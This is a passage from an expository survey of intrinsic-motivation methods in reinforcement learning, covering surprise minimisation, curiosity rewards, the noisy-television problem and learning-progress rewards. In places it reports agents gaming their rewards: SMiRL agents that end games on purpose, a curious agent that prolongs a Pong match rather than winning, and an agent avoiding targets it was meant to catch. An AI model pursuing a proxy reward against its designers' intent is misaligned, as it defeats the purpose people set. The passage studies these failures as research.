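The shrinking reward for reducing error is a problem for agents that also have a task. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) compares information gain with the bonus an agent needs to keep exploring properly. After N visits to a situation, the error in the agent's estimate of its value has shrunk roughly in proportion to 1/√N, but the information gain about what happens there has shrunk in proportion to 1/N. After 100 visits, the error has fallen to a tenth and the information gain to a hundredth. If the weight on information gain stays constant,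 the agent may therefore stop trying the best action too soon and keep losing reward at a steady rate. Rescaling the bonus fixes this, but on a fixed task the agent then does no better than it could by counting its visits. Information gain has an advantage when the reward function changes adaptively.

### Which knowledge-seekers watch the static

The knowledge-seeking agent that resisted the delusion box comes from Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). Its only goal is to explore its world completely, and it needs no teacher to reward it. It now has two main versions. The entropy-seeking agent values observations that are improbable under its overall model, so it is in effect a surprisal seeker that plans ahead. The information-seeking agent values observations by how much it expects them to change its beliefs about which environment it is in.

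*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that seeks surprisal and one that seeks information gain want the same things. But only the surprisal-seeking agent will keep tossing a coin that both know to be fair.

The entropy-seeking agent can fail even where nothing is random. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two possible environments that only one action can tell apart. If the agent's probabilities add up to less than 1, as they do when some of the programs it considers might never produce another observation, it may not take that action.

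*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defined the information-seeking version and showed that it does not treat noise as information. The agent also avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. It behaved as expected in toy experiments. The full agent is a theoretical ideal like AIXI, but it also considers random environments.

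An engineer who builds an approximation has to decide what the agent should learn about. Suppose an agent repeatedly shuffles a pack of cards and then looks through them. If the order of the cards counts as a hidden state, each shuffle creates about 226 bits of uncertainty and each look removes it, so the agent can earn a reward of 226 bits as often as it likes. The limit on total information gain doesn't prevent this, because every shuffle creates new uncertainty. If only the rules of the world count, the agent gets no reward for shuffling and looking, because it already knows that shuffling is random.

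The information term in expected free energy, as given earlier, measures information about hidden states. The television in that example scored no better than the dark room because the model treated its two pictures as random output from an unchanging state. If the model had treated the picture as a state of the screen, drawn afresh on each visit, watching would have scored 0.69 nats every time. That is the same as a first look down the corridor, but the reward would never have run out as the corridor's did. Active-inference researchers use a separate term, novelty, for information about the rules. An agent that seeks only novelty would ignore both the cards and the television, but it would also have no reason to explore once it had learned the rules.

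## Simulated agents that minimise surprise

Researchers have built agents that minimise surprise, and their behaviour can test some of the arguments about dark rooms. The simplest such agent can be worked out on paper. It moves along a line on which brightness rises steadily from 0 at the dark end to 10 at a lamp. The agent expects a certain brightness, senses the brightness where it stands, and moves to reduce the difference. If its expectation never changes, it stops where the light matches that expectation, so it settles in the dark only if it expects darkness. This was Friston's reply to the dark-room objection.

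Now let the agent learn as well. It moves towards the brightness it expects at a rate a, and revises its expectation towards the brightness it senses at a rate b. It comes to rest at

final brightness = (a × first expectation + b × first sensation) / (a + b)

An agent that starts in the dark expecting a brightness of 10 stops at a brightness of 5 if it moves and learns equally fast. If it learns nine times as fast as it moves, it stops at 1, because it gets used to the dark before it has gone far.

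In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) simulated an individual agent in its surroundings, using an agent-based model built on active inference. They trace the paradox to the traditional belief that an agent should carry an accurate model of the world. If accuracy were the aim, an empty room would be ideal because it is the easiest place to model. In a commentary from the same year, *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, they argue that a generative model should be an economical description of how an agent's sensations depend on its movements.

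A moth's whole model might be the expectation that the light gets brighter as it flies. This describes the world poorly, but the moth keeps flying in a dark room because the expectation fails at every wingbeat. The model shows how an animal could avoid dark rooms without knowing much. But the expectation of brighter light functions as a preference, and the modeller decides whether to include it.

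### A reward for familiar states

The agents of Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, get their expectations from experience instead. The name stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. During each episode, such as one game, the program keeps a running estimate p of how often the agent has been in each state, and the reward for reaching a state s is

r(s) = log p(s)

The agent's reward is minus the surprisal of its current state, so familiar states earn more. The estimate of how probable each state is starts afresh with every episode. The agent also receives the current estimate as an input, so it can learn to make certain states familiar. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar at first, but conditions inside it are much more predictable than those outside.

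The estimate ignores what happened just before. An agent that walked the same long circuit every day could predict each step perfectly, yet it would get less reward than one that stood still, because it would visit more states. SMiRL therefore penalises variety even when it causes no prediction error.

In *Tetris*, the player arranges falling blocks into complete rows, which then disappear. Berseth and colleagues used a small board of 40 squares, and the program tracks how often each square is full. If a square has been empty in 19 frames out of 20, finding it empty again lowers the reward by 0.05 and finding it full lowers it by 3.00. New blocks keep arriving, so the agent can keep the board looking the same only by clearing rows. It learned to play almost perfectly without being told the rules or the score, and matched an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Two novelty-seeking programs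 did worse and worse because they built ever more varied piles of blocks.

SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs in scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*. A simulated humanoid robot that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while the program pushed it and threw boxes at it.

Berseth and colleagues used one maze to test whether minimising surprise leads to exploration, as Seth and colleagues claimed. Enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. Searching for the doors increases surprise at first but greatly reduces it later. The best SMiRL agents did search for them, but they learned to do so only with an added bonus for visiting new places. With the SMiRL reward alone, the agent never explored enough to discover the benefit of the safe room. So exploration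 can be the best way to minimise surprise, but an agent that learns by trial and error may still need another motive to discover this.

### Losing on purpose

Berseth and colleagues also report, in an appendix, that SMiRL agents learned to end their games as soon as possible. In *Doom*, dying took the agent back to a familiar starting position. In *Tetris*, it quickly stacked the pieces in a single tower, which ended the game before the board became varied.

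The *Tetris* agent's reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so each move brings a penalty or, at best, nothing. A game that ends after ten moves incurs up to ten small penalties, and one that lasts for 500 moves incurs up to 500. The agent therefore had a reason to end the game early, whereas Klein's man in the dark could predict his own death but only lacked a reason to prevent it.

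Berseth and colleagues fixed this by changing the games. They made the *Doom* player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, losing a game cleared the board but did not end the episode or reset the record of past states, so the penalties continued. The fixes are sensible, and the robots on the cliff and the pedestal still learned to fall less often when every episode had the same length. But the programmers kept these agents from ending an episode by dying or losing, whereas an animal's death is final because of how the world works.

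### The kind of world it needs

Berseth and colleagues say that their method, SMiRL, needs an unstable world, where disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. In a static world, they write, SMiRL "may trivially find low entropy policies", which is the dark room problem. They chose unstable test environments and expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games.

They also proposed measuring a world's instability by estimating the entropy of the states that three players visit: one that presses buttons at random, one that seeks novelty, and a SMiRL agent. If the novelty seeker's entropy is barely higher than the random player's but SMiRL's is much lower, the world is unstable. The table gives some of their estimates. A negative total marks an unstable world.

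| Game | Novelty seeker minus random player | SMiRL minus random player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doom* (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| *Tetris* | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *Carnival* | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| *River Raid* | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| *Gravitar* | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

*Gravitar* counts as stable even though SMiRL reduced its entropy by 26.5, because the novelty seeker increased it by even more. In *River Raid*, the trained minimiser had slightly more entropy than random play. The measure therefore depends partly on how well each program learned, and does not measure whether low entropy helps in the game.

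Low entropy is sometimes what an engineer wants. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a small SMiRL reward to the main reward in a simulation of energy use, and consumption became steadier.

### Two policies in one body

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) gave one agent two policies that take turns controlling it. The Control policy earns the SMiRL reward for what it observes during its turn. The Explore policy earns the negative of Control's total reward, so it does best by leaving the agent where Control's observations will be surprising. Control then has to get the agent back to predictable observations.

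Fickinger and colleagues define a dark room as a state whose observations are as free of randomness as any in that world. They consider worlds in which no two states can produce the same observation. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

H(observations) = H(states) + average randomness of the observations within each state

An agent that maximises only the left-hand side gets stuck at noisy televisions. If three of four rooms are silent and the fourth produces 3 nats of noise, the agent reaches the maximum by spending e³/(e³ + 3), or 87%, of its time in the noisy room. Control prevents this by always walking to a dark room, which makes the noise term the same wherever Explore leaves the agent. Explore can then gain only by varying where Control ends up, so it has to cover the map.

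The proof assumes that a dark room is always a fixed number of steps away, and it guarantees that the agent will come within that many steps of every state. The method therefore relies on dark rooms throughout the environment to keep the agent from getting stuck in one. If Control could not get away from the static during its turn, Explore could again do well by leaving it there.

The experiments used a grid of four rooms, some empty and some full of flashing lights. The SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall, which serves as a dark room for an agent with a limited field of view and is available almost anywhere. The lights distracted a novelty-seeking agent. The two-policy agent visited all four rooms during training. Its Control policy first learned to go to an empty room, then its Explore policy learned to return to the noisy one, and finally Control learned to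 lock the door to make it harder for Explore to get back in.

### Choosing a direction

The two policies can make training unstable, according to Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They also describe a simpler method from 2022, by Andrew Zhao and others, in which one agent learns some skills that raise surprise and others that lower it, and switches between them at fixed intervals. Their own agent decides before each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise, and keeps a score for each option:

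score = |H(agent) − H(random player)| / H(random player)

Here H is the entropy of the states visited by the end of the episode. A large score means this entropy is far above or below the entropy from pressing buttons at random. Hugessen and colleagues tested the agent in a static maze and on maps where butterflies fly at random until the agent catches them.

| Agent | Static maze | Large map with butterflies | Small map with butterflies |
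|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises surprise | Stands still | Catches butterflies | Catches most of them |
| Maximises surprise | Finds the goal | Avoids butterflies | Avoids butterflies |
| Chooses by score | Maximises and finds the goal | Minimises and catches more than half | Maximises and avoids butterflies |

On the small map, even a random player catches most of the butterflies, so an agent differs from a random player at least as much by avoiding them as by catching them. The adaptive agent learned to avoid them, although the task was to catch them. The score measures how much control the agent has, which on this map was a poor guide to what its designers wanted.

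The score does not rule out the noisy television either. Suppose that a screen is blank until the agent switches it on, and that each pixel then flickers at random, lit half the time. If a random player has the screen on for a tenth of the episode, each pixel is lit 5% of the time, an entropy of 0.29 bits. Leaving it on throughout raises the entropy to 1 bit, for a score of 2.49. Never switching it on gives a score of 1, the highest possible for any reduction in entropy. If the static dominates the agent's observations, the rule therefore selects maximising, and the agent leaves the screen on. The rule would favour keeping it off only if the random player had it on for more than about 22% of the time.

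Minimising surprise can also produce opposite results in the same game. In Atari's *Freeway*, where the player tries to cross a busy road, Fickinger and colleagues reported that SMiRL did well, because avoiding surprise largely means avoiding cars. In the tests by Hugessen and colleagues, the surprise-minimising agent scored zero. Both outcomes make sense, because an agent can also avoid cars by never stepping into the road. The two groups used different learning algorithms, which may be enough to explain the difference.

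### What the experimenter chooses

More recent work has applied active inference beyond small grids. *Zero-shot Structure Learning and Planning for Autonomous Robot Navigation using Active Inference* (2025) describes a robot that uses a single system to explore and reach goals, without retuning for each task, in simulated houses and warehouses and in real garages of up to 325 square metres. A theory built around surprise can therefore support a robot that does not sit in the dark. But planners of this type normally include the credit for information discussed earlier, so we can learn little from this robot about whether minimising surprise would be enough without it.

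Berseth and colleagues showed how much an agent's initial expectations matter. Before some games of *Tetris*, they filled the agent's record of past states with pictures of a board they had designed, either a solid box or a checkerboard. The agent then stacked its blocks to resemble the picture, although the game and the reward rule were the same as before. Berseth and colleagues add that what the agent can observe also strongly affects its behaviour, since it can only be surprised by things it senses.

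These simulations support Friston's claim that an error minimiser need not end up in a dark room. They also support his critics, because minimisers did settle for empty rooms, blank walls and standing still when the world allowed it and their expectations did not discourage it. In each case the experimenters chose the world, the agent's senses and the way it acquired its expectations. The debate about real animals depends on which expectations evolution and experience have given them, and a simulation cannot show that.

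## Simulated agents that seek surprise and the noisy television

Schmidhuber's 1990 system rewarded an agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that practice would remove them and the agent would get "bored" and move on. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that this fails in a partly random world. Predictions about the random parts never improve, so the agent keeps being rewarded for visiting them and comes to concentrate on them. He also noted that an agent should master easy things before hard ones, which an agent drawn to its largest errors will not do.

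His remedy was to reward improvement in the predictions, or learning progress. But Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure it. They and many later researchers kept prediction error as the reward and tried to remove the noise from it.

### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

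Pathak and colleagues imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict exactly where each leaf will be. If its reward is the error in the picture it predicts, it will watch the leaves forever. They wanted an agent to be curious about things it can control and things that can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but not about leaves, which it can't control and which don't affect it.

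Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) computes the reward in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each picture the agent sees into a list of 288 numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive pictures and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train the encoder to keep whatever helps to identify the action.
3. A forward model receives the features of the current picture and the action, and predicts the features of the next picture.
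4. The agent's reward is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, multiplied by a constant.

Swaying leaves don't indicate whether the agent turned left or walked forward, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The forward model therefore doesn't have to predict them, and the agent gets no reward for watching them.

Pathak and colleagues tested this by replacing 40% of the agent's picture with white noise while it searched for a vest in a maze from *Doom*. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score. An otherwise similar agent that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. This is good evidence that the filter works against noise unrelated to the agent.

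The filter has two weaknesses. First, nothing in its training makes the encoder represent the approaching car, since the car may not help to identify the agent's action either. Second, it fails when the agent can control the television. Suppose a button switches the set to a random channel. The only sign of a press is that the picture changes, so training now pushes the encoder to represent the picture. If its features sort the channels into k equally likely groups, the inverse model can detect a press whenever the group changes, which happens with probability 1 − 1/k. But the new group is random, so the forward model's surprisal is log₂ k bits. Features that identify the action more reliably are therefore less predictable. With two groups, the inverse model detects half the presses, and the surprisal is 1 bit per press. With eight groups, it detects seven presses in eight, and the surprisal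 is 3 bits per press.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.* The reward was again the squared error in predicting the next features. Agents with ICM's features scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents whose encoder had fixed random weights did so in 70%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere.

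The agents received no signal that a game had ended, so dying only took them back to the start. They learned to avoid dying because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. This familiarity had the opposite effect on the surprise-minimising agents in *Doom*, which died on purpose to return to the start.

A curious agent can score highly without pursuing the goal the game's designers intended. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies became so long that the game software malfunctioned and began cycling through random background colours. OpenAI, where Burda and Edwards worked, reported in a blog post that a curious agent playing against the game's own opponent tried to prolong the match instead of winning it. In *Bowling*, a curious agent beat agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. The researchers think the scoreboard attracted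 the agent, because it flashes unpredictably after a strike. If so, the scoreboard acted as a small noisy television that rewarded good bowling.

Burda and colleagues suggest that following curiosity often raises the score because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents scored lower than random players. The study therefore shows how well curiosity works in worlds that people built to be interesting, but gives less evidence about other worlds.

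### The television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues expected a curious agent to seek the most random events it could find, as the error seeker did in room B. They had not seen this in their games, so they built a maze to demonstrate it.

The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room farthest from the goal. The only external reward was 1, for reaching the goal. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, but agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an extra action that changed the channel at random.

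The television drastically slowed learning for agents with ICM's features and for those with random features, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after long training. Burda and colleagues present the delay as learning curves, each an average of three runs, so the experiment is better evidence that the trap exists than of its size. The reward at the goal also gave an agent that stumbled on it a reason to go back, which an agent with curiosity alone would not have had.

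### A prediction with a fixed answer

The trap soon turned up in a game that wasn't designed to contain it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky actions", where the controller sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use sticky actions to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400 points on average, while an agent with no curiosity scored 2,497.

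The controller was equally unreliable everywhere, so why did the agent go to a doorway? Suppose that the controller ignores a step to the right a quarter of the time. Whether the agent is in the middle of a room or at the door, the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and an agent rewarded for true surprisal would have no preference. But squared error also depends on how different the two possible pictures are. The best prediction is a blend of both, and its average squared error is

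0.25 × 0.75 × (distance between the two pictures)²

The pictures differ by a few pixels around the character in the middle of a room, but show different rooms at the door. The doorway was therefore a noisy television partly because the reward measured surprise by squared error.

Burda and colleagues replaced this reward with random network distillation (RND), which uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each picture into a list of numbers. The predictor network learns to produce the same numbers, training only on pictures the agent has seen. The reward is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, which should be small for familiar pictures and large for new ones.

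Instead of predicting the future, the agent's predictor sees the picture and predicts the output of a fixed function applied to it, so the correct answer contains no chance. The researchers can also give the predictor the same design as that function, so that it is capable of producing the correct answer. They concluded that this removes two causes of persistent error, randomness and a model too limited for its task, and OpenAI's post called the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

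RND agents averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and about 3,700 for the best earlier method that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found all 24 and finished the level. One agent found 21 rooms with curiosity as its only reward. But RND earned no points in *Pitfall!*, and in *Private Eye* it scored 8,666 against a human average of 69,571.

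Once the agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agents' experience. RND rewards rare experiences, whether or not the agents have anything left to learn from them.

### Static that never repeats

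RND removes randomness from the prediction target, but the television still determines which pictures the predictor receives. If the television has 30 channels, each showing one picture, the predictor can train on those 30 pictures until the reward disappears. Static hardly ever repeats, because a black-and-white screen of 42 by 42 pixels can show 2¹⁷⁶⁴ different pictures, a number with more than 500 digits. Whether the reward fades then depends on how well the predictor generalises from old static to new static, which RND's design does not guarantee.

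Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. In Minigrid, a simple world of connected rooms, they added a noisy television by giving the agent an action whose only effect was to fill about half of its next observation with random numbers. RND agents explored well without the television but poorly with it. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. This trapped agents using RND and agents using ICM's features, although both had explored better than agents using simple pixel prediction when there was no television.

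Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested ensembles, in which several networks learn to predict the same thing and the agent's reward is their disagreement. If the networks learn to predict the average outcome of a random event, they agree and the reward vanishes. Ensembles resisted the television in Minigrid but not in the video games, and in *Mario* they did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspect that both RND and ensembles fail when the television shows too many new pictures.

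### Subtracting the expected noise

Their own agent uses the network mentioned in the first section, which also forecasts its own likely error. The reward is the error beyond what the network expected:

reward = (error)² − η × predicted variance

They train the network to minimise a version of the Gaussian surprisal, with an added weight λ on the logarithm:

(error)² / predicted variance + λ × log(predicted variance)

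The number η sets how heavily the agent discounts expected noise, and λ sets how much the network pays for admitting uncertainty. For a fully trained network, the best predicted variance is the average squared error divided by λ. Putting this into the reward shows how much of the noise the agent still earns on average:

average reward = (1 − η/λ) × average squared error

The table compares this prediction with some of the results. The *Mario* scores measure how far the agent got, and the Minigrid scores count the new states it visited.

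| Environment | η | λ | Noise left in the reward (theory) | Score without television | Score with television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mario* | 2 | 1 | −100% | 616 | 715 |
| *Mario* | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 568 | 516 |
| *Mario* | 2 | 10 | 80% | 1,092 | 451 |
| Minigrid | 1 | 0.1 | −900% | 100 | 92 |
| Minigrid | 1 | 1 | 0% | 85 | 5 |

The *Mario* results fit the formula. The agent that kept 80% of the noise in its reward got farthest without a television and lost the most when there was one. (The first row doesn't show that a television helps, since the gain may be chance variation between runs.) In Minigrid, subtracting exactly the right amount should have been enough when both numbers were 1, but the agent saw only 5 new states. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that Minigrid's sparse observations make the network tend to predict little uncertainty. They also raised negative rewards to zero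 in this environment, which may have contributed, because unusually large errors then still earn a reward while unusually small ones aren't penalized.

The remedy works when tuned, but the right setting differs between environments. In *Mario*, the best setting without a television was the worst with one, so it is hard to choose a setting without knowing whether the environment contains a television.

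The subtraction also does not distinguish noise from difficulty. The variance forecast is trained on the network's errors, whatever their cause, so an agent may dismiss as random a pattern that it could slowly learn. The agent is still rewarded for reaching new places only because the network has not yet learned to expect errors there. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance forecasts can be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, which is where an exploring agent goes.

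Their paper also identifies a natural trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Each time the car leaves through the side of the screen, the banks move to new places. An ICM agent kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the new locations nor the explosions. Subtracting the expected noise from ICM's reward stopped this behavior. Another noise-subtracting agent, which predicted pixels, learned that the police would not chase it if it robbed no banks. It explored extremely well in two of its five runs, but in another it stopped exploring.

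### Making sense of an outcome afterwards

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, start from a bet on a hidden die. A player who bets on six loses five times in six and cannot predict any particular result. The average surprisal stays at 0.65 bits per bet, however many bets the player makes. But a player who knows the rules can always explain a loss afterwards, because the die must have shown a number from one to five, while someone who does not know the rules cannot. Jarrett and colleagues therefore ask how well the agent can reconstruct the outcome with hindsight, instead of how well it predicted the outcome.

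One network takes the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary of whatever the agent could not have known in advance. A second network takes the state, the action and this summary, and reconstructs the outcome. The agent earns reward when the reconstruction is wrong. For the bet, the summary can include the roll of the die, so the reward falls to zero once the agent has learned the rules.

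If the summary copied the outcome, every reconstruction would be perfect and the agent would never be curious. Jarrett and colleagues prevent this by penalising summaries that depend on the state or the action, and they add this penalty to the agent's reward. A die roll does not depend on the bet, so the summary may include it. The rule that turns a roll into a win or a loss does depend on the bet, so the second network has to learn it.

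Adding hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a successful curiosity method that is vulnerable to noise, set a new record for exploring *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and preserved the method's performance without them. In principle, this is a cleaner solution than subtracting a variance, because it explains individual outcomes rather than only estimating how large the errors will be. But the agent has to learn the summary and the rules of the world at the same time, and the penalty separates them only approximately.

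### Three causes of errors that do not go away

An agent's errors can persist because the world is noisy whatever the agent does, because the agent's actions cause the noise, or because its model is too limited to learn a real pattern. Burda and colleagues warn that poor learning or an incomplete view of the environment can trap an agent just as true randomness can. *Bank Heist* is probably an example of an incomplete view. Atari games are deterministic programs, so the new positions of the banks presumably depend on something in the machine's memory that the agent cannot see.

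The first two causes are harder to separate than they seem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that sticky actions cannot trap an agent, because the controller malfunctions whatever the agent chooses. Yet the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* became trapped by going where the malfunctions had the largest visible effect. An agent may therefore be able to influence how much effect the noise has, even if it cannot control the noise itself.

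| Source of reward | Noise regardless of the agent | Noise that the agent triggers | Limited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting pixels | Struggles | Trapped | Trapped |
| ICM | Filters it out | Trapped by the maze television and *Bank Heist* | No protection |
| RND | Protected only if the pictures become familiar | Trapped in Minigrid and *Mario* | Protected if the predictor can match its target |
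| Error minus expected noise | Learns to discount it | Escapes if well tuned | Escapes, but may give up on learnable patterns |
| Hindsight | Designed to explain it away | Designed to explain it away | Protected only if the errors look like chance |

The last entry follows from the penalty on summaries. If a weak model fails to learn a rule that links actions to outcomes, the summary is not supposed to supply that rule, so the errors continue to earn reward. But if the outcome depends on something hidden that has no visible connection to the state or the action, the summary can treat the outcome as random.

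### Noisy televisions in 2025 and 2026

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe robust exploration in the presence of noisy televisions as an open problem. Their main concern is speed. They argue that most existing remedies either assume a lot about the environment's states in advance or need so much data to recognise noise that collecting it dominates early exploration. An agent may escape the television only after wasting most of its training on it. Their alternative, Learning Progress Monitoring, returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement.

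Recent tests also differ in what they count as being trapped. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an RND agent with SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a given goal. Adding a noisy television reduced the success rate by similar amounts, about 11% for RND and 8% for SGCRL. But the RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television. It also visited 91% of the 371 possible states, compared with 36% for SGCRL, which is a bad sign because many of those states differed only in what the television was showing.

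*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses coverage as evidence of success. Its agent, C-TeC, earns rewards based on learned features of how states follow one another in time. In a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region, it covered the whole grid, and the experimenters found no sign that the noise had harmed exploration. Full coverage at the end of training is encouraging, but it does not rule out a long delay along the way, which is the failure that concerns Hou and colleagues.

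Researchers also have no standard noisy television. Their televisions have shown random numbers, photographs, changing channels and coloured squares, and some switch on only when the agent presses a button. A method that passes one of these tests may fail another, as ensembles did when they resisted the television in Minigrid but failed in *Mario*.

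## Simulated agents rewarded for learning progress

An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching static because its errors there never shrink. Rewarding the agent for reducing its errors should fix this, but one obvious way to measure the reduction makes static rewarding again. The agent tests its model on an observation, trains the model on that observation, and tests it again. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, object that this kind of comparison works only if the model learns slowly.

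An agent rewarded for learning progress can keep receiving reward from noise if progress is measured on the same number the model has just learned from. Suppose the model forecasts random numbers, and after seeing each one it moves its forecast a fraction a of the way towards it. Its squared error on that number then falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − a)². If a = 1, the model memorises the number and removes the whole error, but it forecasts the next number no better. Even if a = 0.01, the agent is rewarded for removing about 2% of the squared error at every step, indefinitely.

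Schmidhuber's 1991 system avoided this by using a second network to forecast how large the first network's error would be in each situation. The reward was the fall in that forecast after the second network had learned from the latest error. If the forecast is C, the actual error is e and the second network learns at a rate c, then in the simplest case

reward = C − [C + c(e − C)] = c(C − e)

For static, C settles at the average error, so the rewards average zero. Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others predictable. The system's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, which spent most of its time where there was nothing to learn.

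### Comparing like with like

A robot that can do several things also earns a reward for switching from an activity that is hard to predict to one that is easy, if its reward comes from comparing its error now with its error a moment ago. The agent did this when it walked from the static to the unchanging picture. Oudeyer and colleagues expected such a robot to keep switching instead of concentrating on any activity.

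Their remedy, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), compares errors only within one kind of situation, and the robot has to work out the kinds for itself. It starts with a single region that covers everything it can sense and do. When a region holds 250 experiences, the program splits it in two at the cut that makes the outcomes within each half most alike. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors, and its learning progress is

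progress = average error 15 experiences ago − average error now

where each average covers about 25 errors. Apart from some random actions, the robot always picks the action whose region shows the most progress.

In a simulated test, a wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that reacted to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One range of pitches made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, so its distance from the robot was always about zero. A third made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. After 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, then moved on to the motionless toy, which was harder to predict. It largely ignored the random movement throughout. Over 100 simulations, it mastered the harder case about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random.

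The first change of interest may be partly an artefact of how regions are split. When a region splits, both halves inherit the parent's list of errors. Suppose the error is 0.1 in the easy half and 0.9 in the other, so that the parent's average is 0.5. After the split, the easy half's average falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other half's rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even if the robot learns nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues saw a sharp fall on one side of the first split and a rise on the other. Here the effect steered the robot towards something learnable, but splitting a region can also create apparent progress.

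The same group tried IAC on a real robot. We Make Money Not Art, an art and technology blog, describes a Sony robot dog on a baby's activity mat, among objects it could bite, bash or look at. *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, reports that the robot's activities grew more complex in a sequence that nobody had programmed. This is encouraging, but harder to score than the simulation. According to the 2007 paper, there is no single objective way to assess growing complexity, because complexity is always relative to an observer.

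### A network that remembers how wrong the model was

Splitting the world into regions is awkward when each observation is a full-colour picture. Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two neural networks instead.

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action.
2. The agent sees what happens and computes the logarithm of the model's mean squared error.
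3. It stores this log error in a short queue, along with the observation and the action.
4. At regular intervals both networks train. The dynamics model learns to predict better, and the error model learns from the queue how large the errors were before that update.
5. The reward is the error model's forecast minus the dynamics model's current log error.

On static, the error model learns the average log error, so the rewards average zero. Where training has halved the error, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. This reward is close to Schmidhuber's c(C − e), but it uses logarithms, and the forecast is deliberately kept one update behind.

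Because the reward is calculated from logarithms, halving an error gives a reward of 0.69 whether the error falls from 100 to 50 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001. If a model could keep halving its error in a perfectly predictable room, the agent would continue to receive rewards at the full rate there long after the errors had become too small to matter.

New places are a more serious difficulty. Suppose the log error is −3 everywhere the agent has been, and that in a new room it is 0 at first, then −1, −2 and −3 after successive updates. If the error model generalizes from the other rooms, it forecasts −3 on the first visit, so the agent's reward is −3. The next three visits give a reward of 1 each. The total is zero, as it was for the signed fall in error, and with discounting it is negative. How much this matters depends on what the error model forecasts for places it has never seen. Hou and colleagues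 recorded a spike in the reward when the agent reached an unseen part of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so any penalty there was presumably brief.

### How closely the reward follows information gain

Hou and colleagues also argue that their reward tracks information gain about the parameters of the agent's model. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one observation to the next, and that the probability of the data depends on the parameters only through the logarithm of the error. They then prove that

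reward ≥ information gain / c

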